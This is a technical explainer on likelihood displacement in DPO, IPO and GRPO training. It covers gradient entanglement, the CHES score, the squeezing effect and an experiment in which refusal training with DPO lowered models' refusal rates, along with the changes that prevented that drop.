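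The case where both responses in each pair come from the reference model shows how much depends on the size of the KL divergence. The average over all implicit rewards is then −β times the KL divergence, and the chosen responses lie above it by half the average margin $\bar m$. On new pairs, their average implicit reward is therefore

$$\frac{\bar m}{2} - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

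With β = 0.1 and an average margin of 2, the chosen responses lose probability on average only if the KL divergence exceeds 10 nats. We can't tell from the identity alone whether a given run will exceed that threshold.

The fall doesn't require SFT on the chosen responses, either. Razin and colleagues observed it in base models without any SFT, and also under IPO.

### How one gradient step moves both responses

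If responses had no influence on one another, the chosen response in a pair with one label would always become more probable. Kim and colleagues show that, in this simplified case, a gradient step makes a response more probable if its recorded win rate exceeds the win rate predicted by the model's implicit rewards. A response with a single label in its favour has a recorded win rate of 100%, and the predicted rate is always lower. But in a language model the same weights produce every response, so a step that makes one response less probable also changes the probability of others.

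Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-Based Language Model Alignment*, call this coupling gradient entanglement. Write $g_c$ and $g_r$ for the gradients of the chosen and rejected log probabilities. One step of gradient descent on the DPO loss changes the parameters by

$$\Delta\theta = C\,(g_c - g_r), \qquad C = \eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)$$

where η is the learning rate. For a small step, the change in any log probability is approximately the inner product of its gradient with $\Delta\theta$. This gives

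$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) \approx C\,\big(\|g_c\|^2 - \langle g_c, g_r\rangle\big)$$

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) \approx C\,\big(\langle g_c, g_r\rangle - \|g_r\|^2\big)$$

Subtracting the second line from the first gives $C\,\|g_c - g_r\|^2$, which is never negative, so to first order the gap widens unless the two gradients are equal. But the probability of the chosen response falls whenever the inner product of the two gradients exceeds $\|g_c\|^2$, the squared norm of the chosen response's gradient.

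Take squared norms of 4 for the chosen gradient and 9 for the rejected one, with an inner product of 5. In units of $C$, the chosen log probability changes by 4 − 5 = −1 and the rejected one by 5 − 9 = −4, and the gap between them still grows by 3. Other values give the remaining patterns:

| Squared norm, chosen | Squared norm, rejected | Inner product | Change, chosen | Change, rejected | Change in gap |
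|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 3 | +1 | −6 | +7 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 | +3 |

The chosen response can't fall while the rejected one rises, since that would shrink the gap.

Dividing the inner product by both norms gives the cosine similarity, which measures how closely the two gradients align. The chosen response's probability falls when the cosine exceeds the ratio of the chosen gradient's length to the rejected gradient's length. Since a cosine can't exceed 1, both probabilities can fall only if the rejected gradient is longer. On TL;DR, Yuan and colleagues plot cosines of roughly 0.8 to 0.9. At 0.85, both probabilities fall if the rejected gradient is more than 18% longer, and both rise if the chosen gradient is more than 18% longer. When the lengths are closer than that, the chosen response becomes more probable and the rejected one less probable, as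 most people expect from DPO.

In an earlier, longer version of the paper, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) report that the rejected gradient often has the larger norm, which fits the frequent joint falls. Several factors may explain the larger norm. A longer response sums more token gradients. A token to which the model assigns a probability near 1 contributes almost nothing, while an unlikely token contributes a lot. SFT on the chosen responses makes their tokens more likely and so probably reduces the norm of the chosen gradient, which would help explain why Rafailov and colleagues saw the fall after SFT but not without it. DPO itself may add to the imbalance, because the rejected response's gradient tends to grow as its tokens become less likely.

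The formulas cover one small step of plain gradient descent on one pair. Adam rescales each parameter's update, and a batch adds the gradients of other pairs, so the exact thresholds will differ in a real run.

### Shared text

The two gradients are most alike where the responses contain the same words. Suppose the chosen response is "It has a positive sentiment" and the rejected one is "It has a negative sentiment". The words before "positive" and "negative" have identical contexts, so their gradients are identical and cancel in $g_c - g_r$. At the differing word, the gradients conflict, and the step raises the probability of "positive" and lowers that of "negative", as intended. Both responses then continue with "sentiment", but in slightly different contexts.

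Suppose the model gives "sentiment" a probability of 90% after "positive" and 80% after "negative". For simplicity, assume there is only one other possible word and that both contexts use the same two adjustable scores. The gradient for "sentiment" is (0.1, −0.1) in the chosen response and (0.2, −0.2) in the rejected one. The squared norms are 0.02 and 0.08, and the inner product is 0.04. By the formulas above, the word's log probability changes by −0.02 in the chosen response and −0.04 in the rejected one, so the margin grows even though the word becomes less probable in both.

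Yuan and colleagues prove a general version of this result for responses that differ in a single token. The tokens before the difference keep their probability to first order, the differing token's probability changes as intended, and every shared token after it becomes less probable in the chosen response. A longer shared ending therefore means a larger fall. The proof assumes that the model assigns the shared text at least as much probability after the chosen token as after the rejected one. If the two probabilities in the example were swapped, "sentiment" would rise in both responses, by 0.04 in the chosen one and 0.02 in the rejected one.

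One test of the theory trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to label the sentiment of short messages such as "Happy mothers day mom xoxo". In one dataset, each response was a single word, "positive" or "negative". In another, it was a short sentence containing one of those words, and in a third, the sentence also ended with "based on my judgement". The chosen response became more probable only in the single-word dataset. It became less probable in the other two, with a larger drop for the longer sentences. In line with these results, the cosine between the gradients for the chosen and rejected responses was negative for single words and positive for sentences, and it grew with the length of the shared ending. Within one pair of long sentences, the gradients for "positive" and "negative" had a negative inner product, while those for some identical words had cosines close to 1.

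### Falls with a single token

Shared endings can't be the only cause, because Razin and colleagues found large falls in probability even when each response was a single token, such as Yes, No or Never. Their prompts asked a model whether it would say a given statement. They trained each model for one epoch of SFT on the preferred tokens and then ran 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt, with β = 0.1. They repeated this for ten prompts per setting and kept only the runs in which the loss decreased at every step.

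When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer Yes to No, the probability of Yes fell from 0.99 to 0.03 on average. When OLMo-1B and Gemma-2B were trained to prefer No to Never, the probability of No fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and from 0.65 to 0.44, respectively. These figures are the largest drops between any two steps, so they may overstate the net change over a run. They still rule out three proposed explanations as necessary causes: a lack of model capacity, interference between training examples, and interactions between the tokens of a long response.

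To explain the falls, Razin and colleagues look at the last stage of the computation. The network turns the text so far into a vector $h$, the hidden embedding. Every token $z$ in the vocabulary has its own vector $W_z$, the unembedding, and the inner product of $W_z$ and $h$ is the token's score before the model converts scores into probabilities. The theory treats $h$ and all the unembeddings as directly trainable and leaves out the network that produces $h$. With $p_c$ and $p_r$ for the probabilities of the chosen and rejected tokens, and $\bar W$ for the average unembedding weighted by probability, their result becomes, after some rearrangement,

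$$\frac{d}{dt}\log p_c \;\propto\; (1 - p_c + p_r)\,\|h\|^2 \;+\; \langle W_c - \bar W,\; W_c - W_r\rangle$$

The first term comes from changes to the unembeddings and is never negative. The second comes from the change in $h$, which moves in the direction $W_c - W_r$. If the chosen and rejected tokens have similar unembeddings, the subtraction cancels much of what they share. The remaining direction may align only weakly with the chosen token's unembedding, and other tokens' unembeddings may have larger projections onto it.

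An invented example with three tokens and two-dimensional vectors shows the effect. The unembeddings are (4, 2) for No, (6, 0) for Never and (−4, 2) for Yes. No is the chosen token and Never is the rejected one, so $h$ moves in the direction (−2, 2). The table gives the rate of change of each log probability, up to a common factor.

| Token | Probability | Through the unembeddings | Through the hidden embedding | Total |
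|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 80% | +0.5 | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| Never | 10% | −3.0 | −8.8 | −11.8 |
| Yes | 10% | −1.2 | +15.2 | +14.0 |

The update moves $h$ away from what No and Never have in common. Both become less probable, but Never loses far more than No, so the preference loss still improves. Real unembeddings have thousands of dimensions, but Razin and colleagues found a similar geometry in all three models. For the token pairs they tested, the part of $W_c - W_r$ perpendicular to $W_c$ was larger than the part along it.

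With $h$ fixed, only the first term remains and the chosen token's probability cannot fall. Razin and colleagues use this to question Ren and Sutherland's earlier proposal that the fall comes from the squeezing effect, in which pushing down an unlikely output during training moves probability towards the most likely one. Ren and Sutherland's analysis assumed a fixed hidden embedding and one-token responses, and in that setting the upward push on the chosen token always outweighs the squeeze. The squeezing effect may still influence where the probability goes. A theorem by Yuan and colleagues, in which single-token training works as intended, also freezes the hidden states, so it does not contradict the single-token falls.

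### The CHES score

For responses of several tokens, Razin and colleagues derive a further term that depends on the hidden embeddings at every position. Each embedding in the chosen response interacts with each one in the rejected response, and also with the others in the chosen response. The interactions have weights between −2 and 2 that depend on the model's next-token probabilities. On average, more than 69% of these weights were positive across the models and datasets they examined, so they simplified the expression by setting all of them to 1. The result is the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

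$$\text{CHES}_x(y_c, y_r) = \langle H_c, H_r\rangle - \|H_c\|^2$$

Here $H_c$ is the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and $H_r$ is the same sum for the rejected response. Like the condition on gradients, the score is an inner product minus the chosen response's squared norm. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. Computing the score takes one pass over the data and no training.

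To test the score, Razin and colleagues randomly selected 5,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and ranked them by CHES. They took 512 pairs each from the bottom of the ranking, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the top. They then trained a separate copy of the model on each subset with DPO and measured the average change in the log probability of that subset's chosen responses. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with pairs ranked by edit distance, which is the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other, adjusted for length. They also repeated it with pairs ranked by the inner product of the two responses' last hidden embeddings.

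The CHES ranking matched the outcome exactly in each model. Chosen responses lost more probability in subsets with higher scores, and gained probability in those with low scores. Neither alternative ranking predicted the falls. In the subsets selected by those rankings, the chosen responses nearly always gained probability, and the few falls were small. Razin and colleagues report similar findings on AlpacaFarm, another preference dataset, and with IPO.

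The failure of edit distance seems to conflict with the GPT-2 experiment, where a small edit in the middle of a sentence caused a fall in probability. The results probably differ because of the data. The GPT-2 pairs were near copies with the same ending. In a general dataset, two responses can differ in most of their words and still have similar embeddings, or they can share many words in a different order.

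Each run in the test made only 16 updates, one pass over 512 pairs in batches of 32, so the results show only the initial direction of training. The CHES score also depends heavily on length. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings of different responses were positive, so each extra token in the rejected response tends to raise the score. If every embedding were the same unit vector, the score for a chosen response of $n$ tokens and a rejected one of $k$ tokens would be $n(k - n)$. This is 5,000 for lengths of 100 and 150, and −7,500 when the lengths are swapped. Razin and colleagues found that the rejected response was often the longer one in high-scoring pairs, but they didn't compare CHES with a ranking by length difference, so part of its success may come from length alone. When they later used CHES to filter data for refusal training,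 they switched to a length-corrected version.

### Other pairs in the data

Training on one pair can also lower the probability of another pair's chosen response. When Kim and colleagues took a single gradient step on one pair, its chosen response became more probable and its rejected response less probable. A step on the whole batch made many of the chosen responses less probable. They attribute the difference to similarities in meaning between responses, which cause an update for one response to affect others.

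Training on one preference pair can interfere with another, most obviously when the same response is chosen for one prompt and rejected for the other. Razin and colleagues prove that, for single-token responses, interference doesn't require such a contradiction. Suppose the chosen token for one prompt is Yes, while a pair for a second prompt prefers No to Never. Training on the second pair makes No more probable and Never less probable, and if the two prompts have similar hidden embeddings, it does the same on the first prompt. If No has a probability of 30% there and Never only 10%, the rise in No lowers the probability of Yes by more than the fall in Never raises it. Any two of the prompts they examined had embeddings with a positive inner product, so this kind of interference is likely to be common.

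### When both responses gain

The formulas allow a joint rise as readily as a joint fall, and Yuan and colleagues observed both on the same data. They trained instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B with DPO on TL;DR, without further SFT. In each model, the log probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses moved up and down together from step to step while the margin grew. Over the whole run, they tended to rise in Mistral and fall in Llama. Since the data and β were the same, the direction must also depend on the model. In a separate comparison of nine loss functions, they describe a joint fall as the usual tendency under DPO. Losses with an explicit term for the chosen response consistently raised its probability.

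When training is meant to stop a model from producing certain responses, a rise in the probability of both responses can be a more serious failure than a fall in both. The DPO loss falls as long as the chosen response's log-probability rises more than the rejected one's, so the loss can fall even when an unsafe rejected response has become more probable than it was before training.

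## Where the lost probability goes

The probabilities of all possible responses sum to one, so when the chosen and rejected responses both become less probable, other responses must gain. The DPO loss has no term for those responses. Which of them gain depends on how the model computes probabilities and on what it learned before preference training. According to one account, the gains go to outputs that were already most likely; according to another, they go to tokens whose output vectors align with the difference between the chosen and rejected tokens' vectors.

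### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, start from softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total. Suppose three outputs have probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, and training takes one gradient step of size 1 to lower the log probability of the third. The step lowers the third score by 0.99 and raises each other score by that output's probability, so the first score rises by 0.70 and the second by 0.29. The first output's probability rises to about 0.783, while the second's falls to about 0.215 and the third's to about 0.002.

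The second output loses probability although nothing penalised it. The third had only 0.01 to give up, so about 90% of the first output's gain came from the second. The result is very different if the step penalises a likely output or if all the outputs start out equal:

| Starting probabilities | Penalised output | Probabilities after the step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.29, 0.01 | third | 0.783, 0.215, 0.002 |
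| 0.70, 0.29, 0.01 | first | 0.566, 0.423, 0.011 |
| 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | third | 0.422, 0.422, 0.155 |

For a small step of size η against output $r$, the log probability of any other output $i$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta \log p_i \approx \eta\,\Big(p_i + p_r - \sum_j p_j^2\Big)$$

An output therefore gains only if its probability plus that of the penalised output exceeds the sum of all the squared probabilities. In the first row of the table, that sum is 0.574. The combined probability is 0.71 for the first output, which exceeds the sum, and 0.30 for the second, which does not.

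The formula explains three tendencies that Ren and Sutherland describe. Likely outputs gain probability at the expense of unlikely ones. This effect is stronger when the distribution is already peaked, which makes the squared sum large, and when the penalised output is improbable, which makes $p_r$ small. They also prove that, in a model with fixed hidden vectors, the penalised output always loses probability and the most likely of the other outputs always gains it.

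In a simulated classifier with 50 outputs, pushing down an output with a probability of about 10⁻⁵ greatly raised the probability of the most likely output and lowered that of all the others, including three that had been fairly likely. Pushing down the most likely output instead raised the probability of those three.

Many preference datasets contain responses written by people or other models, and the model being trained would rarely produce these responses itself. The rejected responses are therefore improbable before training, and DPO makes them even less probable. If developers sample the pairs from the model itself, training penalises responses that were more probable to begin with, and the squeeze should be weaker.

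### Why the squeeze can survive the upward push

The example leaves out DPO's upward push on the chosen output. Suppose the second output is chosen, the third is rejected, and both pushes have size 1. The changes to the first score cancel, while the second score rises by 1 and the third falls by 1. The resulting probabilities are about 0.469, 0.528 and 0.002, so the chosen output's probability nearly doubles and the squeeze disappears.

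In the doctoral thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) accepts this but points out that the upward and downward pushes cancel only when the preceding text is identical. For two responses to the same prompt, that is true up to the first word where they differ. After that word, the pushes apply in different contexts and cancel less and less, so the squeeze can build up over the rest of the response.

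Ren tested the idea on a small model that predicts each token from the previous one, with a vocabulary of 16 tokens and fixed random hidden vectors. Both the encouraged and the discouraged sequences were random, so the data contained no pattern to learn. Training on the encouraged sequences alone made the predicted distributions flatter. Adding equally strong pushes against the discouraged sequences made them more peaked. An upward push raises the probability of whichever token comes next in the data, so over many examples the gains are spread across different tokens. A downward push in a given context mostly raises the probability of the same token each time, the one that is already most likely.

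### Tracing the probability in language models

To see whether this happens in language models, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the probabilities of many responses besides the chosen and rejected ones, including ChatGPT paraphrases of both, answers to other questions and strings of random words. All of these eventually became less probable during DPO. Paraphrases of the rejected response fell faster than paraphrases of the chosen one, although neither set of paraphrases was in the training data.

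To see where the probability had gone, they summed the log probability of the model's most likely token at each position in the chosen response. The total rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs of DPO. For a response of 100 tokens, that would raise the typical probability of the top token from 32% to 53%. In the thesis, Ren reports a similar rise when the preceding text is random words, so the model also became more certain in contexts unlike the training data.

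The top tokens in this sum do not form a response the model would write, because the model predicts each one from the preceding text of the chosen response, not from the earlier top tokens. At some positions the top token may also be the chosen one. The measurement shows that the model became more certain in its next-token predictions, but not which complete responses gained probability.

Some of the trained models' output fits the squeezing account. One model repeated "thank you for using me" many times in a single answer, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that a more peaked distribution makes such loops more likely. They also found that the tracked responses lost probability faster when DPO followed ten epochs of SFT rather than one. This agrees with the formula, since longer SFT makes the distribution more peaked and the rejected responses less likely. When they included the rejected responses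 in SFT, making those responses more probable before DPO, the top tokens gained less.

### Tokens that gain through their output vectors

The squeezing analysis holds the hidden vector fixed. Razin and colleagues let it move, as it does in real training, and derive how fast each token gains. With one prompt and one-token responses, the log probability of any token $z$ other than the chosen and rejected ones changes at the rate

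$$\frac{d}{dt}\log p_z = k\,\big(\langle W_z,\, W_c - W_r\rangle + a\big)$$

where $W_z$, $W_c$ and $W_r$ are the output vectors (unembeddings) of that token, the chosen token and the rejected token. The positive factor $k$ and the constant $a$ are the same for every such token. The order in which these tokens gain therefore depends only on how well their vectors align with $W_c - W_r$, and a token's current probability does not affect its place in that order.

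Output vectors partly encode meaning, which is how an opposite answer can win, as "Yes" did in the earlier three-token example.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues find that the gains also depend on how a response's hidden vectors align with those of the chosen and rejected responses. These contributions can be positive or negative depending on the model's predictions, and the researchers say it is difficult to describe in general which responses will gain the most probability.

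### Benign and catastrophic displacement

Razin and colleagues call likelihood displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, for example because they mean the same thing. They call it catastrophic if those responses are much worse, for example because they mean the opposite.

The harm from displaced probability can depend on how many good answers a task has. A request for advice has many, so probability that leaves the chosen answer can easily move to another good one. Mathematics problems have few correct answers, and Razin and colleagues suggest that almost any displacement there is catastrophic. They think this may be one reason earlier studies found that DPO often lowered scores on mathematics and reasoning tests.

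Their single-prompt experiments show both outcomes. The largest falls in the chosen token's probability, described earlier, ranged from 0.21 to 0.96. The table below shows which tokens gained the most probability after 5 and after 100 steps of DPO. Each number is a token's average increase over the runs in which it was among the three largest gainers. A word with a space before it is a separate token from the same word without one.

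| Model | Chosen over rejected | Notable gains by step 5 | Largest gains by step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | "Yes" +0.40 (8 of 8 runs) | " No" +0.44, " no" +0.40 (8 of 8) |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | "No" +0.82 (10 of 10), "Yeah" +0.13 (1 of 10) | "No" +0.84 (10 of 10) |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | "Yes" +0.53 (10 of 10) | " yes" +0.69, "yes" +0.26 (10 of 10) |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | "Sure" +0.79 (4 of 5), "Perhaps" +0.34 (1 of 5) | "Sure" +0.86 (5 of 5) |

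In the most striking case, training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" at first made "Yes" more probable in every run. By step 25, the probability of " no" had risen by an average of 0.90 across all eight runs, and "Yes" was no longer among the tokens with the largest increases. A developer who stopped at step 5 would have had a model that leaned towards the opposite answer, although by step 100 it gave the intended answer with a different spelling.

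Most of the reported falls were also temporary. In four of the six model and token combinations in the main experiment, the chosen token's probability ended higher than it started. The probability of "Sure" in Llama-3-8B fell from 0.98 to 0.39 during training, but by step 100 it was 0.86 above its starting value. If we compare only the first and last steps, these four runs do not meet the definition of likelihood displacement.

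Opposite answers also gained probability in some runs without SFT and in some runs with IPO. In Gemma-2B without SFT, "Yes" gained 0.40 on average in seven of ten runs by step 5, even though the model was trained to prefer "No" to "Never". By step 25, "No" had gained 0.94 in all ten. When OLMo-1B was trained with IPO on the same preference, "No" fell from 0.88 to 0.01, while "Yes", "Sure" and " no" were among the answers that gained. In Llama-3-8B without SFT, however, the shift was benign, from "Sure" to " certain".

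### Responses that nobody wrote

With longer responses, probability can also move to nonsensical text that appears nowhere in the data. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) show this for a bag-of-words model, which gives each word a single probability regardless of word order or context. They prove that DPO moves this model's probability from the chosen response towards sequences made up entirely of the words that most distinguish that response from the rejected one.

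Suppose the chosen response is "the food was good", the rejected one is "the food was bad", and the vocabulary contains only these five words, all equally likely at first. Each gradient step raises the score of "good", lowers the score of "bad" by the same amount and leaves the other three scores unchanged. As "good" becomes more probable, the other words in the chosen response become less probable.

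| Reward margin at β = 0.1 | "the food was good" | "good good good good" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16% | 0.16% |
| 0.1 | 0.22% | 0.97% |
| 0.4 | 0.06% | 24% |
| 1.6 | 0.000000004% | 99.6% |

In this example, the chosen response gains probability at first and then loses almost all of it, even as the margin keeps growing and the loss keeps falling. The example exaggerates the danger, because a real language model uses context and can learn to prefer "good" after "the food was" without preferring it everywhere. But it shows how a loss that depends only on the margin can shift probability to a response that no judge ever saw.

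In the toy tree experiment by Rafailov and colleagues, a network that did use context also moved probability to paths absent from the data. This happened under DPO, IPO and SLiC. DPO's unlimited margin cannot be the only cause, because IPO has a fixed target margin and the usual SLiC loss has no gradient once the gap between the two log probabilities reaches a preset size.

### Where the accounts disagree

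In all these accounts, which outputs gain probability depends on what the model was like before preference training and on how the two responses differ, not on any judge's opinion of those outputs. In all of them, too, the push against the rejected response causes much of the trouble. The accounts differ on which outputs gain and which pairs are most dangerous.

| Account | Predicted winner | When the effect is strongest |
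|---|---|---|
| Squeezing | The output that is already most likely | The rejected response is improbable |
| Output vectors | Tokens aligned with the chosen vector minus the rejected one | The chosen and rejected tokens have similar vectors |
| Bag of words | Repetitions of the most distinctive word | The two responses share most of their words |

The single-token runs count against squeezing as a complete explanation. In Llama-3-8B, "Yes" was the chosen token and its probability peaked near 1, so the squeezing account predicts that it would keep its lead. Instead, most of its probability went to " yes". The vector account is consistent with this, because the vector for " yes" can align better than the vector for "Yes" with the difference between the "Yes" and "No" vectors.

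The squeezing account also doesn't easily explain the refusal experiment in the next section. Razin and colleagues sampled both responses in each pair from the model itself, which should weaken the squeeze, yet they found severe catastrophic displacement.

However, Ren and Sutherland and Ren found that the most likely tokens gain probability across whole responses and even after random text. Squeezing directly predicts this, but the vector account does not clearly explain it.

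The two mechanisms may operate at different places in the same pair of responses. At the first word where the responses differ, the preceding text is identical, so the softmax effects cancel and the movement of the hidden vector matters more. Later, the contexts differ and the squeeze can return. This would reconcile most of the evidence, but an experiment would have to track both effects at each position to confirm it.

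### Negative gradients outside DPO

The squeezing effect comes from softmax, so it can occur whenever training lowers an output's probability. Ren's other examples are reinforcement learning and machine unlearning, which is meant to make a model forget something.

*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) describes the squeezing effect in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. It argues that the cause is the unregulated gradient from "easy negatives", rather than preference training itself. Easy negatives are rejected responses that already have low probability under the model, and their gradient can remain large and noisy even when the loss is small.

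DPO's weighting offers little protection at the start of training because $\sigma(-m)$ is then the same for every pair, including pairs whose rejected response the model would almost never generate.

Reinforcement learning has a related problem. Drawing on joint work led by Wenlong Deng, Ren studied group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1. The model writes several answers to each question, and a checker marks each right or wrong. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then raises the probability of the right answers and lowers that of the wrong ones.

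Right answers sometimes gain very little probability from training, or even lose some, which the researchers call lazy likelihood displacement. To test whether the wrong answers were responsible, they sampled eight answers to each of 40 mathematics questions and made one update with an unusually large learning rate. On most questions, the right answers gained considerably more probability when the update left out the wrong ones.

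The likely cause is interference between answers rather than squeezing alone. GRPO penalises answers the model has just written, so they tend to be more probable than the rejected responses in an outside dataset. But wrong answers often contain correct steps. Asked how many odd primes are below 30, a model listed the primes correctly but stopped its list of odd numbers at 27, so it missed 29 and answered 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalised every token in that answer equally, including the correct steps that also appear in right answers.

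Ren scores this interference by comparing the tokens of wrong and right answers. A high score means two tokens have similar prediction errors and similar hidden vectors, so training against one also lowers the probability of the other. Ren computed the scores for 100 competition questions before training. For one model, the ten questions with the highest average scores included six of the ten whose right answers were most affected, compared with about two for a random ranking.

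These results do not show that developers should drop the wrong answers altogether. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 39.8% on five mathematics benchmarks when trained only on right answers, compared with 41.1% when trained with ordinary GRPO. This is weak evidence that the negative gradients help, because about half of the difference comes from one question on the 30-question AIME 2024 test.

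## When refusal training makes a model comply

Refusal training makes it easy to tell whether displaced probability does harm, because a model either refuses an unsafe request or complies with it. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, but afterwards both models refused far fewer of them.

### The experiment

The models were Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests. The prompts came from *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of unsafe requests with a judge model that distinguishes refusals from other responses. Razin and colleagues kept 435 of its 450 basic prompts and used 85% of those (about 370) for training and the rest for testing.

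Each model wrote two responses to every prompt. If only one was a refusal, the refusal became the chosen response. If both were refusals, or neither was, a separate reward model chose between them. Choosing at random in those cases gave similar results.

Training lasted one epoch, or about 12 updates, with β = 0.1 and batches of 32 pairs. The researchers tried five learning rates and kept the largest one that left the loss lower than at the start.

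On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates on the test prompts fell by similar amounts. IPO also lowered refusal rates, despite its fixed target margin. Every training prompt was unsafe, so these runs did not involve the trade of safety for helpfulness that developers often accept.

### Pairs of two refusals

For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. One prompt asked for an email that would draw retired women into a pyramid scheme. Llama declined in both responses, in slightly different words, and ended each by offering other help, but after training it wrote the email.

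When both responses in a pair are refusals, the pair carries information about how to word a refusal but not about whether to refuse. Training against the rejected refusal also lowers the probability of similar responses, including the chosen refusal and many refusals outside the pair. Most of the remaining responses to an unsafe prompt comply. The log probability of the chosen responses fell on average by 59 nats for Gemma and 48 for Llama. Razin and colleagues compare the effect to their single-token runs, in which opposite answers sometimes gained probability.

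The refusal rates roughly indicate what the other pairs contained. If a share $q$ of all responses are refusals and a share $d$ of pairs contain two refusals, then a share $2(q-d)$ of pairs contain exactly one. For Llama, $q$ was about 0.74 and $d$ was above 0.70, so fewer than 9% of its pairs contained a refusal and a compliant response, and between 21% and 26% contained no refusal. These are estimates because the researchers measured refusal rates at a lower sampling temperature than they used to generate the pairs.

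In more than a fifth of Llama's pairs, the chosen response was compliant, so training on those pairs could lower the refusal rate without any displacement. But when Razin and colleagues trained each model only on the pairs where both responses were refusals, refusal rates fell just as they had on the full dataset. They also fell in a separate run on the pairs with no refusals.

### Three changes that prevented the drop

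Razin and colleagues tried three changes to the training method. The first added an SFT term to the loss, which directly rewards a higher probability for the chosen response. The second replaced the models' own responses with "gold" pairs from the benchmark. Human raters had labelled one response in each pair a refusal and the other a non-refusal, and the responses came from many different models.

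The third change kept only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest CHES scores, which predict the smallest falls in the chosen response's probability. To correct for length, they averaged the embeddings over each response's tokens instead of summing them:

$$\overline{\text{CHES}}_x(y_c, y_r) = \langle \bar H_c, \bar H_r\rangle - \|\bar H_c\|^2$$

If every embedding were the same vector, this score would be zero whatever the lengths of the two responses.

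| Training run | Change in chosen log probability, Gemma | Change in chosen log probability, Llama | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the original pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| DPO on the filtered 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the SFT term |

All three changes prevented the drop, and filtering raised refusal rates more than the SFT term did. The comparison was fair to the SFT term, since the researchers tried three weights for it and kept the one with the highest refusal rate on the training prompts. The SFT term probably helped less because it rewards every chosen response, including the compliant ones in pairs with no refusal.

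The filter mostly removed pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals. These tended to score higher than pairs with one of each, although the score uses no refusal labels. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but refusal rates fell again with larger selections. That makes sense if mixed pairs are as scarce as the estimate above suggests, because a larger selection has to include more unmixed pairs.

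The log-probability of the chosen responses also fell in the filtered runs, by 46 nats for Gemma, yet refusals became more common. When the rejected response complies with the request, training against it makes compliance less likely, and the probability lost by the chosen refusal can move to other refusals. Displacement in the filtered runs was therefore benign in the sense introduced earlier.

The comparison doesn't cleanly separate these changes from the amount of training. Five percent of 370 pairs is about 18, less than a single batch, so one epoch is one update instead of 12. A run on 18 randomly selected pairs would have shown how much the selection contributed. The gold runs also used one-fifth the learning rate of the others, because higher rates failed the stability test. Fewer updates or a lower learning rate could explain why refusal rates didn't fall, but neither easily explains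 why filtering raised them.

### How often same-type pairs occur

The experiment imitates how developers often sample pairs from a fairly safe model and then train it further. The safer the model, the more of its pairs contain two refusals. If the model refuses a share $q$ of requests, the share of two-refusal pairs lies between $q^2$ and $q$. The share is $q^2$ if every prompt is equally likely to be refused, and $q$ if the model either always or never refuses a given prompt.

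In SORRY-Bench's results, Claude 2.1 complied with 5% of the unsafe requests, so at least 90% of pairs sampled from it would contain two refusals. Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 has the opposite problem. It complied with 90% of the requests, so at least 81% of its pairs would contain no refusal. Developers who repeat DPO in rounds, sampling new pairs each time, would get more two-refusal pairs as the model gets better at refusing unsafe requests.

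Developers can avoid the problem by discarding pairs whose responses have the same label, or by sampling until a prompt yields one of each. A model that refuses a given prompt 95% of the time needs about 20 samples on average to produce one compliant response. According to Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, SafeDPO, a variant of DPO for safety training, discards pairs in which both responses are unsafe but keeps pairs in which both are safe. Pairs of safe responses were the majority in Razin and colleagues' data.

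### Evidence from other safety training

No one appears to have published a direct replication of the experiment. The original covers two models with at most 8 billion parameters, one benchmark and a few hundred prompts. Razin and colleagues do not claim the failure is universal, and they note that DPO has often improved general instruction following, which suggests displacement is usually benign in that setting.

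The refusal rate might have recovered with more than 12 updates, since some opposite answers gained probability only temporarily in the single-token runs. But displacement doesn't necessarily reverse with longer training. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) followed Llama-3-8B-Instruct through four epochs of DPO on summaries. Many chosen responses had lost a great deal of probability after the first epoch, and the losses grew as training continued. Because the task was summarisation, this result doesn't show how a longer run would affect refusals.

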